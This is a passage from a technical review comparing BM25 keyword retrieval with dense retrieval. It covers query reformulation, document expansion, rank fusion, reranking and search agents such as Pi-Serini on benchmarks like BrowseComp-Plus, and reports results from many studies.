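They also report that BM25 does better than dense retrieval when the two paragraphs share fewer exact phrases. The evidence is weak because they compared cases where only BM25 succeeded with cases where both did, and left out cases where only the dense model succeeded. The result may just mean that less overlap makes the search harder for both methods.

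One of their examples shows that a second topic in the query can mislead a dense retriever, although Perçin and colleagues found that general padding hurt BM25 more. The query discussed both human rights and a decision on arrest warrants, but the citation concerned only the warrants. Four of Ada-v2's first five results were about human rights.

### Which retriever for which question?

The clearest recent comparison comes from code search, where a query describes a change and the retriever must find the files that a programmer edited. *Embeddings vs. Grep* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 1,265 queries about ten Python projects. On edited problem descriptions, its main dense retriever led BM25 by 0.121 in nDCG@10 when both searched short chunks of files. The lead shrank to 0.034 when BM25 searched whole files, because long files suit it better. On the unedited text that programmers submitted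 with their changes, dense retrieval still led by 0.059 to 0.125. These leads may be slightly too small, because Xue and colleagues tuned BM25's settings on the test queries.

The dense retriever did better on average, but BM25 gave the better result for 24 percent of the edited descriptions and 21 percent of the unedited ones from 2026. Which retriever does better can depend on the wording. For example, one change to the data library pandas concerned a function's "names" parameter. When an edited description used the code's own terms, BM25 ranked the right file first and the dense retriever ranked it seventh. With the original title, the dense retriever ranked the file first and BM25 ranked it eighth, because the words "DOC" and "docs" drew BM25 towards documentation files.

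Choosing the better retriever for each query would have raised nDCG@10 by about 0.09 over dense retrieval alone. Xue and colleagues tried to predict which one would do better using features of the query, its vector, and two language models as judges. Every method scored between 0.47 and 0.54 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Dense retrieval led whole-file BM25 by 0.125 in the quarter of queries whose rarest word in common with the right file was least distinctive, while BM25 led by 0.046 in the quarter where that word was most distinctive. That word can be identified only once the right file is known, because the question alone doesn't show whether a name in it also appears in the gold passage.

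A search system can use both kinds of retriever by combining their result lists. Xue and colleagues did this with a fixed formula that rewards files for ranking high in either list. It raised nDCG@10 from 0.550 with dense retrieval alone to 0.609 on the development queries, and from 0.533 to 0.551 on 539 queries reserved for the final test.

The DPR replication suggests that combining the two retrievers works because each can supply evidence that the other misses. Only 4 to 9 percent of the passages in their first 20 results appeared in both lists. The combination beat the better single retriever on all five datasets, although the gain on CuratedTREC was too small to rule out chance.

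## Can rewriting the question or expanding the index repair keyword retrieval?

Rewording makes BM25 miss a passage when the question and the passage no longer share enough distinctive words. An engineer can restore shared words by changing the question before the search or by adding words to the indexed passages. Other remedies start from the results of a first search. Each remedy fixes the failures caused by some kinds of edits, and most can worsen the results for questions that BM25 would have handled well.

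### Spelling, stemming and letter sequences

A spelling checker that changes "Cannse" back to "Cannes" restores the full 0.454 that the gold passage lost because of the typo. But a checker can change a correct word that isn't in its dictionary, and such words are often technical terms with a high IDF. Perçin and colleagues give the example of "agentic", which is common in recent writing about AI but which spelling checkers often flag as a mistake. A checker that skips every word in the index avoids this damage, but it may miss typos that are themselves words, such as "canes".

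Language models can use the rest of the question to correct a word, but they tend to overcorrect, as Zhang, Sun and colleagues note in *QE-RAG* (2025). The researchers added typing, handwriting-recognition and spelling errors to questions from six datasets and searched with a dense retriever. In a first test on two of the datasets, answers improved when the answering model received either the correctly spelt question or the passages retrieved with it, and improved most with both. Existing methods of rewriting queries helped only a little, and the researchers warn that these methods can amplify an error. For example, a model that misreads a misspelt name may add several words about the wrong person.

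A stemmer repairs mismatches between word endings, such as "take" and "takes", but creates some false matches. Character n-grams, which are short sequences of letters, can also match words despite typos. An index of three-letter sequences stores "Cannes" as can, ann, nne and nes. The typo "Cannse" shares the first two, so it still partly matches. But "canned" shares three, so it matches "Cannes" more closely than the typo does.

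*Selection Is Retrieval, Abstention Is Not* (Lee, 2026) used BM25 with three-letter sequences to choose among 70 actions an assistant can carry out on a device. The right action ranked first for 162 of 164 Korean and English requests that used the catalogue's vocabulary, but for only 85 of 166 paraphrased ones. This method can't match "held" with "takes place" because they share no three-letter sequence.

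### Rewriting the question with a language model

A language model can make that connection. In query reformulation, the model usually expands the question with keywords or with a short passage it writes as a possible answer. The original words stay in the query and still affect the ranking.

The passage about the advertising festival ranks first for the formal question "When is the Cannes Film Festival set to be held?" The scores below use the same settings as before and show the effect of having a model add words to the question.

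| Words added to the formal question | Cannes | Venice | Lions | Cannes minus Lions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.675 | 0.203 | 1.361 | −0.686 |
| take, place | 1.381 | 0.852 | 1.361 | 0.020 |
| take, place, May | 2.178 | 0.852 | 1.361 | 0.817 |
| take, place, April | 1.381 | 0.852 | 1.361 | 0.020 |
| take, place, June | 1.381 | 0.852 | 2.158 | −0.777 |

The synonym "take place" is enough to put the gold passage narrowly first. If the model also generates the answer, "May", the lead over the Lions passage returns to 0.817, the same as with the original wording. "May" occurs only in the Cannes passage and "held" only in the Lions passage, and the two passages are equally long, so the two words' contributions to the lead cancel out.

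*A Reproducibility Study of LLM-Based Query Reformulation* (Bigdeli, Incesu et al., 2026) compared ten reformulation methods on nine datasets under the same conditions, using three retrievers: BM25, the dense retriever BGE, and SPLADE, a neural model that adds related words to questions and passages on its own. The table gives average nDCG@10 for five of the methods, with GPT-4.1 as the language model. The averages exclude DL-HARD because BGE's published score there with the original queries is so low (0.178, against at least 0.357 with any rewrite) that it looks like an error.

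| Query | BM25 | SPLADE | BGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.439 | 0.559 | 0.599 |
| With keywords (GenQR) | 0.493 | 0.532 | 0.594 |
| With one written passage (Query2Doc) | 0.547 | 0.536 | 0.622 |
| With five written passages (MUGI) | 0.546 | 0.528 | 0.624 |
| With text written after reading the first results (LameR) | 0.534 | 0.524 | 0.603 |
| With written text and sentences from the first results (CSQE) | 0.535 | 0.540 | 0.616 |

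All ten methods raised BM25's average. The best ones brought it close to SPLADE's score with the original queries, but not to BGE's. Every method lowered SPLADE's average, probably because SPLADE has already added the useful words. The changes for BGE ranged from a loss of 0.020 to a gain of 0.025. A gain with BM25 is therefore weak evidence of what the same rewriting would do for a neural retriever.

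The gains with BM25 also varied by dataset. Query2Doc raised nDCG@10 from 0.506 to 0.687 on the web searches of TREC DL 2019, but only from 0.236 to 0.260 on financial questions. The methods' rankings under GPT-4.1 and its smaller version, GPT-4.1 nano, had no statistically significant correlation, so the best method with one language model may not be the best with another.

Reformulation should help most when questions and documents are written in different registers. *GreekBarRetrieval* (Beta, Chlapanis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 283 questions from Greek bar exams and 6,308 articles of law. Each query includes the facts of a case in everyday language, such as a pharmacist refusing medicine to a collapsing heart patient. The official solution classifies this as attempted homicide by omission and cites articles with far more abstract wording. The queries average 290 words, and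 some of the facts are irrelevant to the question.

An open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, reduced each query to a short list of legal keywords. This raised BM25's recall@100, the share of cited articles in the first 100 results, from 0.36 to 0.60. Tuning BM25's two constants raised it only to 0.41, even though Beta and colleagues chose the values using the test questions. Translating everything into English raised it to 0.38. The rewriting replaced everyday words with legal ones and removed padding, but Beta and colleagues acknowledge that they have only indirect evidence of how much each change contributed.

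The dense retriever Qwen3-8B scored 0.67 with the original query and 0.73 with a rewritten one, so BM25 narrowed the gap but did not close it. In another version, the model repeated a cycle ten times: it read BM25's results, kept the useful articles and wrote a new query. Recall@100 reached 0.67, and nDCG@10 reached 0.43, up from 0.20 with a single rewrite and the best of any system in the study. But the ten rounds took about 27 minutes per question on a desktop computer, while plain BM25 took less than half a second.

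### When the model guesses wrong

If the model guesses "June" instead of "May", the Lions passage leads by 0.777, more than it did before the expansion. The error is hard to notice because the Lions passage contains "June" and so seems to confirm the guess. Guessing "April" would be just as wrong but would do no harm in this collection, because no passage contains that word.

Query expansion often adds wrong words without hurting BM25. In *Tracing and Taming Hallucinated Terms via Subsequence-Association Filtering and Breadth-Aware Selection*, Jaiswal, Uprety and Tiwari (2026) found that Query2Doc added an average of 43 words per query, 28 of which appeared in none of the documents judged relevant. HyDE, which writes a hypothetical answer document, added 87, including 57 such words. Even so, Query2Doc improved BM25 on all six of their collections, and HyDE improved it on five. A filter that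 cut the number of such words to about four per query gave BM25 lower scores than unfiltered Query2Doc on all six. With SPLADE, however, Query2Doc lowered the score on five of the six.

Query2Doc repeats the user's question when it builds a query for BM25, which gives the user's own words more weight. This protects a question that already retrieves the right passage. If the model adds "September" to "When does the Cannes Film Festival take place?", the Venice passage outscores the Cannes passage by 1.583 to 1.381, but if the question counts twice, the Cannes passage scores higher, by 2.762 to 2.435. The same weighting makes a bad question harder to repair. If the formal question counts three times, adding "take place" and "May" no longer lifts the Cannes passage above the Lions passage.

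On some datasets, query expansion works much better when the language model knows the subject, but on others this makes little difference. In *LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries* (2025), Abe, Takeoka and colleagues sorted questions by whether the model could answer them without help. On MS MARCO web searches, adding a passage written by Llama 3 8B raised BM25's nDCG@10 by 0.040 when the model could answer the question and lowered it by 0.011 when it couldn't. On Natural Questions, the gains were 0.094 and 0.074, so the passages added useful vocabulary even when the model couldn't answer. On the biomedical questions of BioASQ, BM25 did not clearly do worse when the model couldn't answer.

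A method that only paraphrased the question neither improved nor worsened results on the unfamiliar web searches, so it is the safer choice for private records, which the model knows nothing about. Jaiswal and colleagues also cite earlier work that found expansion helps mainly when the generated text contains information from the evidence. In those cases, the model could often have answered without searching.

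Query expansion also fails on ambiguous queries because the model tends to expand the most popular meaning. On a set of ambiguous web searches, Abe and colleagues found that adding keywords raised BM25's nDCG@10 by 0.113 but lowered recall@100 by 17 points, because documents about the less common meanings dropped out of the list.

### Adding words to the index

Doc2query expands the passages rather than the question. It uses a neural model to write questions that a passage might answer, and appends them to the passage before indexing.

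Suppose such a model adds "When is the Cannes Film Festival held?" to the Cannes passage. The passage now contains "held", and "cannes", "film" and "festival" each occur twice. Its length grows from 8 to 12 words, which reduces the score for each match. "Held" also becomes less rare, so it adds less to the Lions passage's score. For the formal question, the Cannes passage now scores 1.224 and the Lions passage 1.045. The Cannes passage leads by 0.179, whereas it trailed by 0.686 before the predicted question was added. The system needs no language model when the user searches.

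A badly predicted question stays in the index and affects every later search. If the model appends "When is the Cannes festival?" to the Lions passage, a near-miss becomes a stronger match. A later version, Doc2Query--, therefore scores each predicted question against its passage and keeps only those above a threshold. *Doc2Query++* (2025) describes the first version's gains over BM25 as modest. *SAM-D2Q* (2026) reports that a larger model improved on those gains, but that results are mixed on whether today's language models do better than that model.

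Lee tested a simpler addition, a list of aliases for each action in the catalogue. The aliases came only from the existing names and descriptions, not from the test requests. With them, the right action ranked first for 51.2% of paraphrased requests, up from 38.0%. The content of the aliases mattered, because the figure was only 34.9% when the entries were padded to the same length with function words and 12.7% when the aliases were assigned to the wrong actions. Adding example requests as well brought no further gain.

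Aliases work well for names, codes and product terms, where someone can list the alternatives in advance. No one can list every description a user might give, and nearly half of Lee's paraphrased requests still failed with only 70 entries to choose from. Lee also wrote the test requests, so real users might paraphrase more or less heavily.

### Learning from a first search

Pseudo-relevance feedback treats the top results of a first search as relevant, adds typical words from them to the query, and searches again. RM3, the standard method for BM25, can supply synonyms from the collection itself, but only if the first search finds something useful.

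The formal question retrieves the Lions passage first. Adding that passage's words "advertising" and "trade" to the query would increase its lead over the Cannes passage from 0.686 to 2.280. The survey *Query Expansion in the Age of Pre-trained and Large Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that expansion with generated text helps queries whose first search finds little, while classical feedback strengthens what the search has already found.

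The measured gains are small. In tests by Bigdeli and colleagues, RM3 lowered BM25's average nDCG@10 over all nine datasets from 0.421 to 0.412 but raised average recall from 0.626 to 0.646. A related feedback method raised recall@100 on the Greek questions by only 0.01. Feedback also doesn't repair typos. Penha and colleagues found that RM3 improved BM25's nDCG@10 by 0.036 on the original TREC-DL-2019 queries, but by less than 0.01 after a single typo.

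*CeQe* (Kahirov, Deshpande and Sundararaman, 2026) takes its feedback from a dense retriever instead. A second neural model processes the question together with each of the dense retriever's top passages and scores the passage's relevance. The method then adds up to ten of the words that most influenced these scores to the BM25 query. For a question about the population of the area around Brown State Fishing Lake, it added "county", "kansas" and "census", and BM25 then found a passage that neither retriever had found alone.

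This raised BM25's recall@100 from 0.32 to 0.47 on Natural Questions and from 0.56 to 0.67 on TREC-COVID, a collection of scientific papers. On FEVER, where the claims already resemble the Wikipedia sentences, recall fell from 0.71 to 0.70. The size of the gain on Natural Questions is uncertain. The same study reports a rise from 0.75 to 0.92 on that dataset when it combines BM25 with dense retrieval. If 0.75 is the score of BM25 alone, it conflicts with the starting value of 0.32.

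The added words come from real passages, so the method can't invent names. It can still copy words from a related but wrong passage that the dense retriever ranks highly. It also needs a dense index, so the relevant measure is how much BM25 adds to that index. Replacing plain BM25 with the expanded version in a combined system improved recall@100 by 2.5 percent.

### Combining several rankings

Reciprocal rank fusion merges result lists by giving each passage 1 / (60 + rank) from each list and sorting passages by their totals. The original festival question ranks the Cannes passage first and Lions third, while the formal one ranks Lions first and Cannes second. Fusing the two lists puts Cannes first, by 0.0325 to 0.0323. Fusion is useful when one wording fails and others succeed, and it doesn't require knowing which one fails.

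Penha and colleagues fused the rankings from all their automatic variations of each query. Averaged over seven ranking methods, the fused rankings scored 3 percent lower than the original query's on TREC-DL-2019 and 10 percent lower on ANTIQUE. For BM25, nDCG@10 fell from 0.480 to 0.475 on TREC-DL-2019 and from 0.229 to 0.200 on ANTIQUE. Fusion was usually better than searching with a single variation, but not better than searching with the original query.

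Many of those variations contained typos or poor synonyms, so the test shows that fusion limits the damage from bad wordings, but not how much it could gain from good ones. Fusing BM25's results for only the three misspelt versions on TREC-DL-2019 gave 0.304, which is better than any of the three alone but still far below the correctly spelt query. Fusion helped because the misspelt versions often had different words intact.

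A system can limit the damage from poor feedback words in the same way. *Candidate-Constrained Retrieval-Augmented Generation for LongEval-RAG* (2026) describes a design that puts six feedback words into a separate query and fuses its results with those of the other wordings, so feedback from wrong passages spoils only one of the lists.

In tests by Kahirov and colleagues, fusing BM25 with a dense retriever raised recall@100 on all seven datasets, by an average of about 10 percent over BM25 alone. On the Greek questions, however, fusing plain BM25 with Qwen3-8B lowered recall@100 from 0.67 for Qwen3-8B alone to 0.64, because BM25's results were much worse.

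A dense retriever can also bring in near-misses. In a check of 90 questions, *BM25 Wins at Scale* found that the dense retriever's first ten results included 57 of 431 confirmed evidence items and 115 of the documents planted as traps. Fusion would add to those traps' scores in the combined ranking.

### Why reranking comes too late

A reranker processes the question together with each candidate passage and reorders the candidates. It can match "held" with "takes place", and it can move the gold passage back up when padding in the question has pushed it from first place to fortieth. But it can't add passages to the candidate list. If BM25 returns one candidate for the formal festival question, the reranker receives only the Lions passage. With two candidates, it also receives the Cannes passage and can move it to the top.

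Reranking only reorders the candidate list, so it can't raise recall above that of the list. In Lee's test, BM25 with aliases ranked the right action first for 51.2 percent of the paraphrased requests and in the top five for 81.9 percent. A neural model that reordered those five ranked the right action first for 69.9 percent of the requests. A perfect reranker could have reached 81.9 percent, or 92.2 percent with a list of 20 candidates.

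Longer candidate lists take more time to rerank. Kahirov and colleagues found that a small reranker took 44 milliseconds to process 128 passages and a larger one took 410. With no limit on the length of the list, reranking took between 25 and 86 seconds per question.

A longer list of results is also not enough when the query is badly worded. For the misspelt queries of Penha and colleagues, BM25's recall averaged 0.25 in the first 100 results and 0.48 in the first 1,000. The longer list gave BERT more relevant passages, but BERT still ranked them worse than with the correctly spelt query because its input contained the same typo. Correcting the query first helps both retrieval and reranking.

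### Have the remedies faced adversarial questions?

Most of these tests used ordinary questions, paraphrases or artificial typos. The main exception is the ARC Challenge set, school science questions that Clark and colleagues selected because a keyword retriever and a word-association program both got them wrong.

Boratko and colleagues had people rewrite the search queries for some of these questions and found that simple changes could greatly improve the sentences retrieved. When they gave DrQA's reader sentences that people had marked as relevant, its score rose by 42 points on a subset of the questions. A better query could therefore often retrieve the evidence, but a program might not write that query or choose the same sentences.

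*Answering Science Exam Questions Using Query Reformulation with Background Knowledge* (Musa, Wang and colleagues, 2018) automated the first step with a program that kept only the words it classified as essential. One question describes a spoon that becomes warm while stirring tea and asks how the heat reached it. One version of the program reduced this to "heat tea transferred spoon", and the system then searched once with each answer option added. The complete system outperformed several strong systems of its time, but it also used a separate model to assess whether a sentence supported an answer, so the gain can't be attributed to the rewriting alone.

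None of these studies tested question rewriting or index expansion on the Quizbowl questions that people wrote while watching a keyword system fail. A language model might undo many of the writers' edits. If it can identify the archivist of the Vienna Musikverein as Karl Ferdinand Pohl, it can put his name back into the Brahms question, and BM25 can match it again. It couldn't do this for a description of a colleague or a project in a company's files.

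Results on the existing Quizbowl questions would overstate how much rewriting the question or expanding the index helps, because the question writers were attacking a system that used neither. A fair test would show writers the results of the repaired system and let them try again.

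## Does an agent that searches repeatedly overcome bad wording?

A search agent writes its own queries, so BM25 doesn't have to rely on the user's wording. The agent also reads the results and decides whether to search again, so it can still find evidence that an earlier search missed. Some agents now do very well with BM25 on hard questions, but their accuracy still fell in the few tests that reworded the questions.

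For the formal festival question, "When is the Cannes Film Festival set to be held?", the Lions passage ranks first. An agent can see that this passage is about advertising and search again for "Cannes film festival". Dropping "held" puts the gold Cannes passage first, with a score of 0.675 against 0.564 for the Lions passage, so the agent doesn't need a synonym. But the agent could also accept "late June" from the Lions passage and stop searching, or search next for "Cannes Lions dates" and move further from the evidence.

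An agent's searches depend on each other because the same model writes them all from the same question, and each result influences the next query. If the agent copies a misspelt name into every query, every search can miss the evidence. Three independent searches, each with a 40 percent chance of missing the evidence, would all miss it only 6.4 percent of the time, but an agent's three searches could all miss it more often.

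### Pi-Serini and BrowseComp-Plus

The benchmark BrowseComp-Plus has 830 questions and a fixed collection of 100,195 documents, which average about 5,200 words. Its questions tend to describe things instead of naming them, as the Quizbowl writers did to defeat keyword search. One asks for the school mentioned in a November 2019 interview with an artist. The only clues to the artist's home town are its population of about 114,000 and the date when the current spelling of its name appeared, around 1316. On average, a question requires 6.1 evidence documents, of which 2.9 contain the answer.

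Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Search with PI-SERINI*, tested whether BM25 is good enough for such questions when a strong model does the searching. Their agent, Pi-Serini, has three tools:

- The first sends a query to BM25, stores up to 1,000 results and shows excerpts from the top five.
- The second shows more of the stored results, ten at a time by default.
- The third opens a document, 200 lines at a time by default.

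The prompt instructs the model to use short keyword queries and to look further down the results before repeatedly rewriting a query. After 210 seconds, the program blocks the tools and instructs the model to answer. The earlier agent in the table always received the top five results of each search.

| Agent and model | Retriever | Accuracy (%) | Evidence documents among all results (%) | Evidence documents shown to the model (%) | Cost of all 830 questions |
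|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier agent, GPT-5 | BM25 | 58.3 | 61.7 | 61.7 | $400 |
| Earlier agent, GPT-5 | Dense (Qwen3 8B) | 73.0 | 79.0 | 79.0 | $361 |
| Pi-Serini, GPT-5 | BM25 | 74.6 | 90.5 | 62.7 | $95 |
| Pi-Serini, GPT-5.5 | BM25 | 83.1 | 94.7 | 73.6 | $292 |
| Pi-Serini, Claude Opus 4.7 | BM25 | 69.8 | 81.2 | 43.3 | $247 |
| Pi-Serini, Claude Haiku 4.5 | BM25 | 54.8 | 94.1 | 58.2 | $194 |

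With GPT-5 and BM25, accuracy rose from 58.3 to 74.6 percent, slightly above the earlier agent's result with a dense retriever. Hsu and colleagues regraded the earlier runs with their own judge, GPT-5.3-Codex, so the scores are comparable. The benchmark's official protocol uses Qwen3-32B instead, according to *Self-Evolving Search Index* (2026).

The recall of 90.5 percent is less impressive than it looks, because it counts every document in the stored lists, and those lists could hold up to 11 percent of the collection after GPT-5's 11 searches per question. The share of evidence documents that GPT-5 saw rose only from 61.7 to 62.7 percent, so the gain in accuracy probably came mostly from something else, such as being able to choose which documents to read. The comparison can't isolate the cause, because BM25's settings, the number of results, the tools, the prompt and the stopping rule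 all changed together.

A separate test with GPT-5.4 varied only the number of results per search. Increasing it from five to 1,000 raised the share of evidence documents in the stored lists from 70.5 to 95.8 percent. The share shown to the model peaked at 74.7 percent with 50 results, so the longer lists mostly added documents that were never shown to the model.

### Why set k1 to 25?

Pi-Serini sets BM25's constants to k1 = 25 and b = 1. The usual range for k1 is 1.2 to 2. Anserini, the search toolkit behind Pi-Serini, defaults to k1 = 0.9 and b = 0.4. The table shows the fraction that multiplies a word's IDF in a document of average length.

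| Occurrences of the word | k1 = 0.9 | k1 = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.29 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.67 |

Only the ratios between the fractions affect the ranking, so it doesn't matter that the fractions for k1 = 25 are small. With the default k1, ten occurrences count 1.7 times as much as one, so a document that mentions each query word once in passing can score almost as high as one devoted to the subject. With k1 = 25, ten occurrences count 7.4 times as much. Setting b to 1 fully adjusts for length, so a document twice as long needs twice as many occurrences for the same score. Both changes make sense for long documents, where many words occur by chance.

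Hsu and colleagues chose the setting by trying combinations of k1 and b on 100 questions sampled from BrowseComp-Plus itself. The best combination was near k1 = 16 and b = 1, although the main runs used k1 = 25. On a 100-question subset, k1 = 25 raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 64 to 82 percent, and k1 = 16 raised it to 81.1 percent.

The main results include questions used for tuning. This probably inflated the scores very little, because only two constants were adjusted and 16 and 25 gave similar results. But the setting fits this collection of long documents and would need testing before use on an index of short passages. The 18-point gain also suggests that some earlier comparisons made BM25 look weak by using its defaults.

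### Wrong turns

The models in the table searched the same index with the same tools, but their accuracy ranged from 54.8 to 83.1 percent. One reason is that they react differently to poor results. On the question about the artist's school, GPT-5.5 guessed that the home town was Warrington and found nothing useful. It then went back to the clues about population and spelling, identified the town as Crawley and found the musician Dani Sylvia. Claude Opus 4.7's first search returned a title that mentioned another musician, Renato Paris. Most of its later searches were about him, including several about the Italian city of Forlì, a pattern Hsu and colleagues call premature branch commitment.

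The first search matters because its results influence all the later ones. Hamidi Rad, Bigdeli and colleagues (2026), in *Question's Gambit*, replaced only Pi-Serini's first search and kept the same BM25 index and the rest of the loop. Their method works in four steps:

1. The agent's model splits the question into separate clues.
2. BM25 searches for each clue, and a second model expands the clue with vocabulary from the results.
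3. BM25 searches again with the clue, its expansion and the full question.
4. A reranker scores all the documents found against the full question and passes the best ones to the agent.

This raised GPT-5.5's accuracy from 83.1 to 90.5 percent, so even a strong agent running over a dozen searches per question had not made up for a weak start. Some of the gain may come from the reranker rather than better queries.

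Later searches can also add little. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026) tests whether agents can find papers that would inspire a given research project. About two-thirds of the gold papers the agents saw came from the first search, which used the query as written. In one case, a follow-up search found a gold paper that the retriever had ranked below 100th for the original query. In another, the follow-ups narrowed to a subtopic and missed gold papers that the retriever had ranked in the top 30 for the original query. In exploratory tests in *DeepStress* (2026), some agents responded to irrelevant results by switching to more restrictive queries with quoted phrases, while others hardly changed their queries.

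### Queries that suit BM25

Agents often write the kind of query that BM25 handles best. In *SAGE*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave the research agent DR Tulu different retrievers to search collections of up to 50,000 scientific papers. Each of the 600 short-form questions describes one paper by its publication details, its figures and the references it shares with another paper. A further 600 questions are open-ended and ask for background literature, and their scoring gives more weight to the most relevant papers.

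| Retriever, ten results per search | Short-form: right paper found (%) | Open-ended: weighted recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 81.2 | 30.7 |
| gte-Qwen2-7B (dense) | 63.0 | 33.0 |
| ReasonIR (dense) | 49.3 | 26.2 |

Hu and colleagues attribute BM25's lead on short-form questions to DR Tulu's use of keyword queries, such as "RetinaQA knowledge base question answering ACL". The dense retrievers were trained on questions in ordinary language.

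That can't be the whole explanation, because another agent, SearchR1-32B, wrote queries in ordinary language and BM25 still led, 35.0 percent to 17.5 and 12.9. The papers average over 13,000 tokens, and each dense retriever had to compress a paper into one vector. The questions also quote the titles of related papers and shared references, which BM25 can match exactly. Removing this part of the questions hurt DR Tulu with BM25 more than removing the publication details or the figures did. The results therefore show how well agents and BM25 work together on questions full of exact names, but not on questions that avoid them.

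### What happens as the collection grows

*BM25 Wins at Scale* tested the same 500 questions about an invented company on increasingly large document collections. The smallest has 1,144 documents, including 722 gold documents, the 326 near-miss traps and 99 documents that resemble evidence for unanswerable questions. Each of the 27 larger collections adds about 25 percent more documents to the previous one, and the largest has 511,959. Since the smallest collection already contains all the evidence and traps, any drop in performance as the collection grows comes from the added background documents.

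The same language model, Qwen3.6-27B, answered the questions under every method. With BM25 or a dense retriever, it received the top five chunks for the user's question. As a file agent, it had no index and could only list folders, search for exact strings and open files, with up to 80 model calls per question. The score is the share of required facts in the answer, or zero if the answer is wrong overall.

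| Documents | Tokens (millions) | BM25, one search | File agent | Dense, one search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,144 | 1.7 | 74.7 | 77.4 | 58.1 |
| 2,254 | 3.0 | 71.4 | 75.4 | 55.7 |
| 6,980 | 8.5 | 70.1 | 69.9 | 51.0 |
| 21,614 | 25.6 | 64.9 | 62.6 | 44.2 |
| 42,587 | 50.2 | 61.2 | 58.9 | 40.7 |
| 131,876 | 154.7 | 55.2 | 50.9 | 36.0 |
| 511,959 | 600.8 | 50.5 | 30.7 | 29.9 |

According to the paper, BM25 overtakes the file agent near 10 million tokens. That figure is rounded, since BM25 was already 0.2 points ahead at 8.5 million. BM25's lead stayed below five points up to 155 million tokens and reached almost 20 only in the full collection. There, the file agent used up its 80 calls on 31 percent of the questions, but its accuracy also fell on the others.

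The file agent's main weakness was its search tool. A second experiment, on 150 of the questions, kept the same model but replaced its folder and string tools with a BM25 search tool.

| System | Score, smallest collection | Score, full collection | Found any gold document, full collection (%) | Calls per question | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, one search | 81.3 | 54.8 | 71.6 | 1 | 5,800 |
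| File agent | 87.1 | 36.9 | 39.0 | 36.1 | 895,000 |
| Agent with BM25 | 90.1 | 69.4 | 78.0 | 5.8 | 101,000 |

(Calls and tokens are for the full collection.)

In the full collection, the swap raised the agent's score from 36.9 to 69.4 and cut its token use by almost 90 percent. But in code search, Xue and colleagues found that an agent's search tool mattered far less than its language model. Exact-string search may be good enough for a single software project but not for half a million documents.

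The agent with BM25 also beat a single BM25 search by 14.6 points. Its first search had to use the original question, so it started from the same five chunks as the single search. Later searches raised the share of questions for which it had found at least one gold document only from 71.6 to 78.0 percent, a net recovery of just over a fifth of the questions the first search had missed. Much of the gain probably came from reading more of the documents and finding further evidence once the agent had a good starting point.

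### What repeated searching costs

The agent with BM25 used about 17 times as many tokens as a single search. Pi-Serini used even more on its harder questions, with a median of 271,000 tokens per question for GPT-5.4. Over 80 percent of those tokens were repeated text that the provider could bill at a lower rate. The average cost per question was about $0.11 with GPT-5, which made 15 tool calls, and $0.35 with GPT-5.5, which made 19.

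GPT-5.4's accuracy on 100 questions rose only from 82 to 83 percent when Hsu and colleagues raised the time limit from five minutes to an hour. Searches can be far slower on local hardware. Those that Beta and colleagues ran on Greek law took 27 minutes.

### When the question itself changes

*BM25 Wins at Scale* also includes a small test that compares different wordings of the same question, which none of the results above do. It uses about 150 paraphrased questions and the collections of 1,144 and 2,254 documents. On the smaller collection, the file agent scored 73.3, BM25 63.9 and the dense retriever 51.8.

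The right baseline for the paraphrase scores is the original wording on the 150-question sample, which was easier than the full set of 500. The paraphrases probably come from the same 150 questions, though this is not explicit in the paper. In two judging sessions with the original wording, BM25 scored 81.3 and 82.1, and the file agent scored 87.1 and 86.3. Paraphrasing thus lowered BM25's score by 17 to 18 points and the file agent's by 13 to 14. The paraphrase scores come from a separate judging session, so small differences may be due to the judge.

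The file agent lost less, as expected of a system that chooses its own search terms, but its score still fell by about 15 percent. The paper concludes that BM25's advantage persists under altered wording. This is true of its lead over the dense and graph-based methods, but the tests don't show that BM25 would still beat the file agent in large collections, because both paraphrase tests used collections where the file agent was already ahead. The agent with BM25 was not tested on paraphrased questions.

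Jang and colleagues give the most direct evidence on agents that use BM25. In the systems they tested, the model decides whether to search. At least one of two human rewrites changed this decision up to 55 percent of the time. Random variation in the model's output doesn't explain the changes, because the rate on SQuAD was still 44.6 percent with sampling turned off. A changed decision is not always an error, but misspellings also made the larger model more likely to skip a search it needed, which happened in up to 9.4 percent of cases.

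The most capable system in the study was Search-o1, in which the model writes search queries as it reasons. Misspellings lowered the accuracy of Search-o1 with the 32-billion-parameter model QwQ-32B from 63.4 to 50.6 percent on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions require several facts. The table compares Search-o1 with a single search that uses the same model, with results averaged over three runs.

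| Dataset | One search: original (%) | One search: misspelt | Search-o1: original | Search-o1: misspelt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 28.8 | 17.1 | 38.2 | 29.2 |
| Natural Questions | 42.3 | 35.0 | 53.5 | 59.6 |
| TriviaQA | 65.9 | 57.9 | 77.6 | 72.0 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 28.6 | 16.7 | 62.2 | 49.0 |
| HotpotQA | 28.7 | 21.1 | 60.2 | 51.7 |
| MuSiQue | 6.5 | 3.9 | 33.8 | 24.0 |

Search-o1 lost a smaller share of its accuracy than the single search on every dataset. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, it lost 21 percent of its accuracy, while the single search lost 42 percent. The apparent gain on Natural Questions is unreliable because the scores for the original questions varied widely between runs. Measured in points, however, Search-o1 lost more than the single search on the three datasets whose questions need several facts. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, Search-o1 still scored far higher with misspelt questions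 than the single search did with correctly spelt ones.

Bad wording can also take effect several searches later. One person's rewrite of a question about two films contained the typo "3,000 Yearst". The agent's first two queries nearly matched those for the original question, but by the fourth it was looking for a Korean film, although *Harvest: 3,000 Years* is Ethiopian. Across the rewrites, queries that drifted further from those for the original question missed the gold documents more often, though the correlation was modest (−0.35).

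The agent did not make up for human rewrites by searching more. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, it averaged 4.3 searches for the original questions and 4.1 for the rewrites, and its accuracy fell from 61.0 to 57.1 percent. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 27.0 to 14.6 percent. The rewriters could leave out information as long as the answer stayed the same, so some of the loss may come from vaguer questions.

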